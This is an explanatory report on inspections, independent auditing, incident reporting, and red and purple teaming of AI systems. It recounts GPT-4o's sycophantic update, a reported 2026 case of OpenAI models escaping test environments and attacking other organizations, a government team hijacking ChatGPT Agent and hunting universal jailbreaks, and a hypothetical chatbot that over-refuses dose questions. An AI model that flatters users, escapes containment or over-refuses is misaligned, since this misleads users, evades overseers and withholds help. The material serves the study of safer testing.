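The evidence is stronger for ordinary government inspections, which can lead to a fine. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from a list of eligible workplaces. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury compensation costs. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the researchers had found no harm to the companies' sales, credit ratings or ability to stay in business.

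The same three researchers later studied a federal program that sent inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the US average, again choosing some of them at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, also a 9 percent reduction. Both studies compare an inspection with no inspection, so they don't show whether a friendly inspector would have prevented more injuries than a stern one, or whether a visit without the threat of a fine would have worked as well.

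Publicity can affect companies that nobody has inspected. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000. A workplace fined just above the cutoff is probably much like one fined just below it, except for the press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this similarity to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. Similar workplaces nearby had 73 percent fewer violations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, and OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved compliance to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

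OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and a press release could also change which workplaces it visits, which complicates the estimate. Johnson discusses this problem in an appendix. Johnson told the Corporate Crime Reporter that only about 1 percent of inspections led to fines of $40,000 or more. Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, said in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that he doubted the effect would last, and pointed out that a company with a hundred smaller violations would never appear in a press release. The study is good evidence that companies improve when they see another company in trouble, but whether the named company also improves is a separate question.

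In 2012 Slovenia introduced a policy of publishing the names of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than 5,000 euros in tax. Van Erp reports in *Shaming and Compliance* that taxpayers reduced their debts by 8.5 percent before the first list came out, but 96 percent of the businesses on that list were also on the next one. Van Erp takes this to mean that the threat worked but the shaming did not, although many of the businesses that remained may have had no money to pay. An AI company might likewise do more to avoid bad publicity than it does after receiving it.

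### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

An auditor can be independent of a company without being hostile to it. The best evidence on the effects of independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

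Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Engineers from technical colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been accurate earned more.

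The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys). According to the repeat measurements, 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them worked under both systems at the same time and told the truth more often under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their emissions, measured in a separate survey at the end of the experiment, were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other plants, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

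The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, whether anyone checked their work, and how much they earned for accuracy. It can't show how much each change contributed, so a company that copies only one of them shouldn't expect the same result. The reduction in pollution probably also depended on the regulator, which could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. Under the new system, auditors could be friendly with the plant manager and still report the correct number, because the manager no longer decided whether they would be back the next year. The same problem arises over who pays the evaluators of AI systems.

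*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat that roughly doubled how often government inspectors visited some industrial plants. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator usually punished the worst polluters and was already using its own judgment to find them, and many of the extra visits went to plants it would not have punished anyway.

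### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

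The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many pilots were reluctant to do so because the FAA could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it.

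If a pilot reports a violation to NASA within ten days and the FAA learns of it from another source, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the license. For this protection to apply, the violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases in which the pilot was not qualified or competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

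For everything else, NASA staff remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, who can use it as proof of having reported. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in more than two million reports. That record probably builds more trust than the written promise, since exposing a single pilot would make thousands of others hesitate to report. NASA also uses the reports to warn other pilots about hazards that may exist at other airports or in other aircraft.

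As with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units, the number of reports doesn't measure how often something goes wrong. Nobody has compared similar aviation systems with and without the immunity, so it is hard to say how many accidents the immunity has prevented. It also protects the person who made the mistake, whereas an outside tester who finds a flaw in a chatbot is reporting somebody else's mistake.

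### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine cooperation and pressure in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator usually can't tell in advance which companies want to do the right thing. Punishing all of them will antagonize the willing ones, and trusting all of them will let the others take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest starting with persuasion almost every time. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, and finally takes away the company's license. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off.

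Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. The severe penalty at the top is partly meant to make companies take persuasion seriously. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in negotiations, since a regulator that constantly talks to companies may come to share their views.

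Braithwaite (2018) still considers deterrence a weak strategy, to try after somewhat less weak ones have failed. Threats and punishment can provoke defiance, which in his view usually outweighs the deterrent effect on the offender. But he wants to keep deterrence because it can support other strategies and may slightly deter other offenders.

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue that escalating step by step may be wrong when the potential harm is catastrophic, because waiting to see whether persuasion works is too dangerous. It may also fail with a company that wants to comply but doesn't know how, and many regulators visit too rarely for a company to notice that one response has led to another. It can also be unfair, because two companies that break the same rule can receive very different penalties depending on how agreeable they were.

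Penalties at the top also need political support, as nursing home regulation in Australia showed. Braithwaite and colleagues had recommended unannounced inspections and tougher enforcement, but the government adopted neither at the time. Consumer groups turned to other issues, and two industry associations competed to resist the inspectors. One asked its members to fill out "monitor the monitors" questionnaires. By 1994, officials were treating the standards as minimums and taking pride in how many homes met them.

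The government later replaced these inspections with accreditation funded largely by fees from the homes. In the first three years, it withdrew funding from only one of about 3,000 homes for failing the standards. Newspapers began reporting horrific neglect again, and the government brought in more unannounced inspections and stronger penalties. This suggests that Australia had kept the friendly conversation at the bottom of the pyramid but lost most of the pressure that was supposed to make companies listen.

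### How AI developers differ

There are thousands of nursing homes, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a study like the one in California would have too few companies to tell the effect of an inspection from chance. A regulator may also hesitate to shut down one of the few companies that can do something its government wants done. The same testers and developers will also meet repeatedly. That could help, because in the Australian study respectful disapproval worked only when inspectors and homes had a link with each other. But it also gives them more time to become friends and grow reluctant to cause each other trouble.

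Publicly naming AI companies may also work differently. An OSHA press release could frighten hundreds of similar employers, but an AI company has only a few main competitors, and they would already have heard the news.

Gujarat had a legal limit for soot, and two engineers with the right equipment could agree on whether a chimney exceeded it. Independent inspectors who rated the same 50 Australian nursing homes also agreed closely. AI testers and developers have no comparably settled standards. They can agree on what a chatbot said and still disagree about whether it was a failure, which makes it harder to tell whether a developer honestly disagrees or is being defensive. The lack of settled standards also makes escalation harder to justify, because a company can fairly ask which rule it broke.

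AI products also change much faster than nursing homes. An AI developer may replace its model several times in the 18 to 20 months between inspections in Australia. The engineers in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney, but a second tester rechecking a chatbot's advice about methotrexate would need the same version of the model and its surrounding software. The developer would have to keep a copy of both.

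## Red teams inside AI companies

A red team inside an AI company usually has the same employer as the engineers whose work it attacks, and sometimes the same boss. This could make cooperation easier, since everyone should want a safe product, but it also means that someone above both teams can tell the testers to stop.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, journalism and one company's account of its own mistake. This evidence can show how a company came to ignore a finding, but not how often that happens.

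### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked them to suggest others. Eight worked at technology companies, five of them as red teamers, two as engineers who also did red teaming, and one as a product manager. Two worked for firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, one was an engineer at a government research institute, and one was a risk management expert who had tested a government chatbot.

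The researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered the participants' daily work, their methods, and how they dealt with colleagues before and after finding a problem. Two researchers then labeled passages in the transcripts and settled disagreements by discussion. They sorted the resulting 266 labels into 31 categories and then into broader themes.

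This is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of problems occur, but it can't show how common they are. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and their average age was 26. All of them worked in one country, where the government takes a close interest in what chatbots write. The researchers heard mostly from testers, and the managers and engineers involved might describe the same events differently. The study also had no comparison group of companies where red teams got what they asked for.

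### Letting the blue team win

Eleven participants said red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a missed release date. Ren and colleagues call the reaction to such findings "organizational resistance".

One tester at an outside firm said the pressure had been building from the start of a project. By the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

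Adversarial framing made this easier for the boss. When a company treats a test as a contest, a manager who wants fewer problems can ask the testers to let the other team win. If both teams had shared credit for each repair, that request would have made no sense. But the boss would still have wanted to avoid the trouble, and might have asked the testers to call a serious flaw minor instead.

Another outside tester described attacking weather prediction software. His team first generated entertaining fake reports of weather disasters, which the leaders liked enough to consider using for promotion on social media. Then the testers paused the sensors that fed data to the AI. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. The leaders were furious, ordered the testers to stop, and hinted that this kind of testing could not continue.

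The testers had been attacking the system the whole time, so their adversarial method can't explain why the leaders changed their minds. The second problem they found would have cost far more to fix than the first. This is only one person's memory of one project, but it suggests that a manager can enjoy a red team's work until it threatens the product.

At a company with an app for virtually trying on clothes and makeup, people joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The engineer who told this story said the app's early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company under a lot of pressure. The director might have won an argument with the red team, but had no authority over Apple's standards.

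### Aiming for second worst

Some companies do just enough testing to avoid punishment, a pattern that Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". One red teamer worked at a social media company whose AI wrote comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues divided up a list of keywords the AI was not supposed to use, and their meetings covered only those words. A risk management expert worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. His team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

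The chatbot that told a patient to take methotrexate every day would pass a test that checks only for forbidden words. The testers could work hard and get on well with the engineers but never find the mistake, because somebody else had decided what counted as a failure before they started.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said it did no more than it had to because violations were common in the industry, regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers. The company therefore wanted to avoid being the least compliant in AI safety but aimed "to be the second least". That target gets easier to meet whenever a competitor gets worse, and a regulator that punishes only the worst offender gives every other company a reason to adopt it.

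Staff testing a chatbot for psychological therapy did more than the minimum. When they noticed that a user was in distress, they offered to meet the person and arranged for a human counselor to follow up. The company also shortened its psychological questionnaires, because people found them confusing or lost patience when an AI asked the questions. Ordinary users revealed this problem, which the psychologists advising the company had not anticipated.

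### When testers know the developers too well

Several participants both attacked systems and suggested repairs. One safety researcher planned attacks, watched how the system responded, and wrote reports advising other departments on improvements. This resembles purple teaming, except that one person does the work of both attacker and defender.

Ren and colleagues warn that working closely with developers can make a red team's attacks predictable, which they call "organizational inertia". One participant said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs connected to that training, so they become less creative and walk into the developers' "defense trap". For example, a tester who has worked with the chatbot's engineers for a year may know that they worry about wrong amounts. Her focus on amounts might lead her to test hundreds of them and overlook schedules,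 as the engineers did.

The evidence for this drawback of cooperation is thin. The participant who described the trap was a university researcher, not a company's own tester. The other main example, from the risk management expert, involved an unchecked assumption rather than a close relationship. The expert's manager told the red team to use its imagination instead of trying attacks already documented online, assuming that the engineers had fixed those. Perhaps they had, but the red team couldn't find out without ignoring its instructions.

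Still, testers could plausibly pick up the developers' blind spots, and the Defense Science Board gave a similar warning about red teams captured by their own bureaucracy. One testing firm in the study recruits especially aggressive users and places them among its professional testers. An AI company could keep the testers who know its system well, add some who have never met the engineers, and rerun the old attacks automatically.

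### Six juniors against seventeen seniors

In one government project, six junior red teamers tested a system that seventeen senior engineers defended. The participant who described it said that blue teams, the defenders, also tended to outnumber red teams in his company's own tests, which put the testers under social pressure. His boss had implied that the testers should not be too harsh. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

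This could affect a meeting about a flaw, because 17 of the 23 people in the room have a reason to think the system is sound and may later have a say in whether the other six get jobs. The testers may have a lot of psychological safety among themselves and still not persuade anyone else. But Ren and colleagues give the size of both teams only for this project, so their study can't show whether developers fix fewer flaws when they outnumber the testers.

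A red team's standing can also improve. The participant from the government project found a way to automate part of his team's work, and the red team eventually took over leading the exercises from the blue team.

Managers also gave unpleasant work to people with little power to refuse it. At one company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left, and women gradually took over the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that in-house testers typically have secure jobs but may not be able to turn down a red-teaming request. Companies are trying to move the work to outside vendors, often overseas, whose employees probably have even less power to argue with a product director.

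Research on ordinary software offers better evidence that a tester's standing matters. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Developers were more likely to fix a bug if the person who reported it had a better reputation, or if the people handling it were on the same team and worked near each other.

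Some of this may be reasonable, since people with good reputations may report more important bugs and describe them more clearly. But a newcomer who finds the methotrexate error might benefit from asking a respected engineer to report it with her.

### The ChatGPT update that felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI discounted a warning from experienced testers who were not in open conflict with the developers. On April 25 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

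OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. During one stage of training, software scores the model's answers using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

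The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. The company then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what the staff called a "vibe check", and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the designers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the designers' doubts and released the model.

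*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a clearer warning. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had reported that this version felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy. But according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

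Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, the people who decided on the release may have heard that the model felt off, but not why.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it every day, which the product team already cared a lot about. The flattery that the testers had noticed probably made people come back more often, so the users' approval was less reassuring than it looked.

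OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In Argyris's terms this is double-loop learning, at least on paper, because OpenAI changed its rules for approving updates.

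As an immediate fix, OpenAI went back only to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less validating. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. This is better evidence than a new rule that OpenAI had learned about safety, because outsiders tested how the model behaved. But by then OpenAI also had the results of a study of its users and many reports of troubling conversations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the testers' warning alone. In October, the head of ChatGPT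 told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A rule that lets testers' doubts block a launch matters most under that kind of pressure.

### Agreeable colleagues

Employees who work on responsible AI can run into similar trouble with colleagues who like them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many others declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements.

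The participants mostly described product teams as agreeable, though some engineers became defensive, and others acknowledged a criticism but said they would do nothing about it. One woman who had worked at a large company said nobody had been antagonistic to her suggestions; they just felt pressure to launch. Companies judged people by measures such as revenue and monthly users, so an engineer who delayed a launch over an ethical problem could hurt her career even if all her colleagues agreed with her.

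One participant avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. She chose this cooperative framing deliberately, and found that everyone could support it. It would suit the methotrexate error, because everyone agrees that a good medical chatbot should not poison patients. It works less well if the right answer is not to use AI at all, which several participants thought was sometimes the case.

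Reviews went better while a team was still working out its idea, but teams often waited until they had trained the model. One participant thought earlier reviews would remove most of the anger and wondered why teams came so late. But early reviews may go better because the teams that come early care more about ethics. Ethics staff also worked more with willing teams and sometimes gave up on the others, so a company could have a lot of excellent cooperation, but mostly with the teams that needed it least.

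Even a willing team may change very little. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, spent a year following a team of 37 people who made a web dashboard for businesses. Security consultants spent two months attacking the product and reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. They then taught 23 team members about attacks in a three-day workshop, which the developers enjoyed. The team fixed about 77 percent of the vulnerabilities within two months of the workshop, and eventually fixed almost all of them.

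Six to ten months after the workshop, developers said they were more aware of security but couldn't point to specific changes in how they worked. Managers had mainly wanted to reduce the number of open vulnerabilities. Nobody was in charge of security, and one developer said nobody would notice if the team did no extra work on it. In a later paper, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) report that members of a group that went through such a consultancy saw a need for change but defended the structure that prevented it.

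This was one team, and its product wasn't AI, but hostility can't explain the result. Good relations with the consultants may have helped the team fix the flaws the consultants found, but nobody had the time or responsibility to look for similar flaws elsewhere.

Open conflict between developers and testers may still do harm. *Sources of conflict between developers and testers in software development* (Zhang, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) traced 50 conflicts to the work process, the people involved and poor communication. *The impact of conflict judgments between developers and testers in software development* (Zhang, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2013) linked personal conflict to lower opinions of the software's quality and lower job satisfaction. Because these are people's judgments, conflict may have made the software worse or only made people think it was worse. Bad software could also have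 caused the conflict.

### Warnings at American labs

Pressure to launch can weaken a test before it finds anything. A New York Times report, carried by The Straits Times and Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes two employees who warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. According to the report, the employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

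In November 2026, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported similar fears at both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Employees accused managers of putting the technology race ahead of safety, according to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). The reporting suggests that the pressure people described in the Chinese interviews is not limited to China or to junior testers, though it isn't a survey, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

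Companies sometimes delay a launch because of a late finding. The news site Hvylya, summarizing an investigation by TIME, reports that five members of Anthropic's red team were at a conference in February 2025 when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that a new version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. The team spent hours studying the results in a hotel room and still wasn't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days.

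Like Anthropic's team, OpenAI's testers were unsure, but OpenAI released its update anyway. Both warnings came shortly before a launch, so late testing can't explain why the companies responded differently. The reason may be that a possible weapon is more frightening than an odd tone, and that Anthropic's team had a trial result while OpenAI's testers had an impression. The companies may also have given their testers different amounts of influence.

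### Telling the causes apart

In the Chinese interviews, adversarial framing, late testing, junior testers and launch pressure often occurred together, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Two of these factors were absent from the GPT-4o update, where the testers were experienced and there was no open contest. OpenAI heard their concerns because of their experience but still overruled them, and they had no power to stop the launch. A junior tester whose finding automatically delays a release might achieve more than a respected designer who can only advise.

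Launch pressure is the hardest cause to isolate because almost everyone in these studies had something to launch. University researchers come closest to being an exception. Two whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said they reported findings directly to regulators, which companies largely avoided. But academics also have different employers and careers, and may find it easier to report a problem in a model that isn't theirs.

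A large AI developer could learn more by running an experiment on itself. Because it releases many products and updates, it could randomly choose which ones a red team joins at the design stage and which it tests only at the end. The same testers would work on both groups, with the same power to delay a release. Afterwards, people who didn't know each product's group could test them all for unreported flaws. To study framing, the company could keep the timing the same and randomly decide whether the testers score points against the developers or share the credit for repairs.

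## Testing in which attackers and defenders work together

Banks and security companies have written detailed procedures for purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together on each attack and each repair. AI developers have borrowed parts of the method, often to test safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a bank is worried about a gang that steals employees' passwords and uses them to reach the payment system. The testers start by finding out how the gang has attacked other companies. *Purple Team Part 2*, the security company mnemonic's account of its first year selling such exercises, shows why this research matters. Some of the company's testers kept using their usual tools and had a limited understanding of real attackers until colleagues who study criminal groups helped them.

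Next, the two teams divide the attack into perhaps 20 steps and agree on what the defenders should see at each one, such as a log entry, an alert or a blocked login. They need to agree beforehand because almost any trace in a log can look like a detection after an attack.

The testers then carry out the first step while the defenders watch their screens. Someone has to record exactly when each step happens so that the defenders can match it to their logs. Staff at mnemonic first did this in a Word table, then in a spreadsheet with nearly 27 columns, and finally with software that runs the steps and records the times automatically.

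The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), which gives instructions for banks, lists several ways defenders can miss a step in an attack. The attack may leave no trace in the logs, or a trace that nobody recognizes. It may set off an alert that staff misjudge. Staff may also block the attackers' route only after the attackers have what they came for. The bank might need to collect more data if the attack left no trace, or train its staff if they misjudged an alert. A red team that works alone can report that it reached the payment system, but it can't see the defenders' screens, so it may not know which repair the bank needs.

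After the repairs, the testers repeat the attack. If the defenders caught 8 of the 20 steps the first time and now catch 18, the bank is better protected against those 20 steps. But the defenders knew which steps to expect, and they could have got the same score by checkbox patching, such as writing a rule that recognizes the testers' software. To find out whether the defenders learned more than that, the testers should vary the steps or try them somewhere new. The ECB suggests, for example, repeating an attack on a remote desktop system if the first test used a company laptop.

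### What a secret test can measure

A joint exercise can't measure how defenders respond to a surprise attack, because they know when to expect it. In a secret test, a bank finds out whether the night shift notices the attack and whether anyone wakes the person with the authority to shut down payments. The company mnemonic prefers to announce its exercises because secrecy causes stress and takes a lot of administration, but it also says that these exercises are not meant to simulate a full attack in real time.

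In a secret test, defenders may believe the attack is real and shut down systems that customers depend on, or call the police. The European Central Bank tells the few people who know about the test to stop it immediately if they can't prevent the defenders from involving outsiders.

### Secret first, then together

Large financial firms in the European Union have to do both kinds of test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a standard for realistic red-team tests on systems in everyday use. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that has applied since January 2025, according to the ECB (2025), made such tests compulsory for the firms that the authorities select. These firms must undergo one at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) explains. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took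 effect in July 2025 and sets out this sequence:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A small control team inside the bank chooses the testers and proposes which functions they will attack; the authority checks both | Up to 6 months from the authority's notice to the proposal |
| Threat research | An outside firm studies who might attack the bank, and the control team picks at least three scenarios | Usually about 4 weeks |
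| Secret attack | The testers attack live systems without the defenders' knowledge | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports | The control team tells the defenders about the test, and each side writes down what it did | Within 4 weeks for the testers and 10 for the defenders |
| Joint exercise | Both sides replay the attack, then work together on weaknesses it revealed and on anything the testers couldn't try | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
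| Repair plan | The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them | Within 8 weeks after the authority accepts both reports |

Testers who get stuck during the secret attack can receive a "leg-up", the rules' term for help such as access to an internal system, so that they don't spend all 12 weeks on one obstacle. If the defenders discover the test, the control team can often use a cover story to explain what they found. The control team may turn the rest of the test into a joint exercise only as a last resort and with the authority's approval.

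The ECB warns that defenders may find it hard to switch from a "defensive attitude" to a cooperative one right after the secret phase. A possible reason, based on Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability, is that the defenders learned only afterwards that someone was grading their last three months of work. The ECB advises testers to go first by explaining their tactics and acknowledging what the defenders did well.

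The Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same bank during the test. It wants banks to use the test to learn. NASA's reporting system for pilots works on a similar principle, but the separation is weaker in the bank tests because the bank's supervisors later see the findings and the repair plan.

For every finding, the repair plan must include a root cause analysis, the staff responsible for the repair and an expected completion date. These requirements are meant to prevent checkbox patching, but a bank could still treat them as a formality and write an empty paragraph about root causes, just as a nursing home can write an empty care plan. The plan doesn't have to include a retest, and the next compulsory test may be three years away. The bank also chooses its own testers, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors.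 However, the authority takes part in every stage and can reject testers who don't meet the requirements.

Much of the evidence for purple teaming comes from people who run the exercises or sell them. The ECB draws on its experience of earlier tests. The company mnemonic says its exercises "have proven effective" but gives no detection rates from before and after them. Such accounts are more useful for learning how to organize an exercise than for judging how much safer it makes a bank.

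### Breaking and fixing at Microsoft

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work in eight lessons. The red team only looks for problems, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them.

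One lesson from red teaming is to start with the harm a product could do where people will use it. The same model might help someone write stories or summarize patients' records, and a mistake matters much more in the second case. Another lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, so a red team that tries only sophisticated attacks can miss what real attackers would do.

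Bullwinkel and colleagues also explain why repairs are harder in AI than in ordinary software. Engineers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional security flaw. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, they may not know how often it would do so, why it did, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team had to send it each request 50 times and label the pictures by hand. Engineers checking whether they have fixed the chatbot's advice on methotrexate would likewise need to ask many times and in different ways, because one safe answer might be luck.

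In one case, the red team found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems. The engineers updated the component, which removed the known flaw, and also isolated it from the rest of the network. Isolating the component is a small example of safety learning, because it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

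Microsoft used a "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 language models. A red team attacks the model, the developers change it, and they repeat this until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Repetition matters because a repair can create a new problem. For example, developers might train a medical chatbot to refuse questions about doses, then find in the next round that it refuses to tell someone who has taken too much methotrexate to get help. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that continual purple teaming "may be more effective" than a single round of red teaming. They didn't compare the two on similar models, so their evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

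Their test of the later Phi-3.5 models suggests that safety training may extend beyond the cases developers worked on. The developers had done this stage of training only in English, but the models' refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three are widely used, however, and the team said it still needed to find out how well this held for languages with less written material.

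The last of the eight lessons is that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They want developers to make attacks cost more than an attacker could gain, which requires testing and repairing the product for as long as it is in use.

### Testing safeguards with two governments

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its voluntary joint testing with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These accounts are among the most detailed public descriptions of an AI developer working with outsiders to attack a system, repair it and test it again.

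In one test described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Early access had helped CAISI's testers understand how the product worked. They found two flaws that seemed useless because other protections stood in the way, then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

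CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A fast fix can be a narrow one, though, and OpenAI doesn't explain what its engineers changed. Perhaps more interesting, CAISI kept working on the two flaws when they looked harmless. A tester paid for each working attack would have had less reason to continue.

In May 2025 the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get around a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

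The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, it changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or further trained the systems that detect misuse. OpenAI also kept a set of the jailbreaks to test its monitoring. As with the bank's 20 steps, OpenAI can use this set to check that the monitoring catches known attacks, but it needs new attacks to find out whether the monitoring catches anything else.

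Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The testers received several versions of the company's classifiers, which are designed to detect and block jailbreaks, along with models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They could see the classifiers' scores while they worked, so they could tell when a failed attack had come closer to succeeding. At critical times, the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day. Anthropic doesn't say how long its repairs took.

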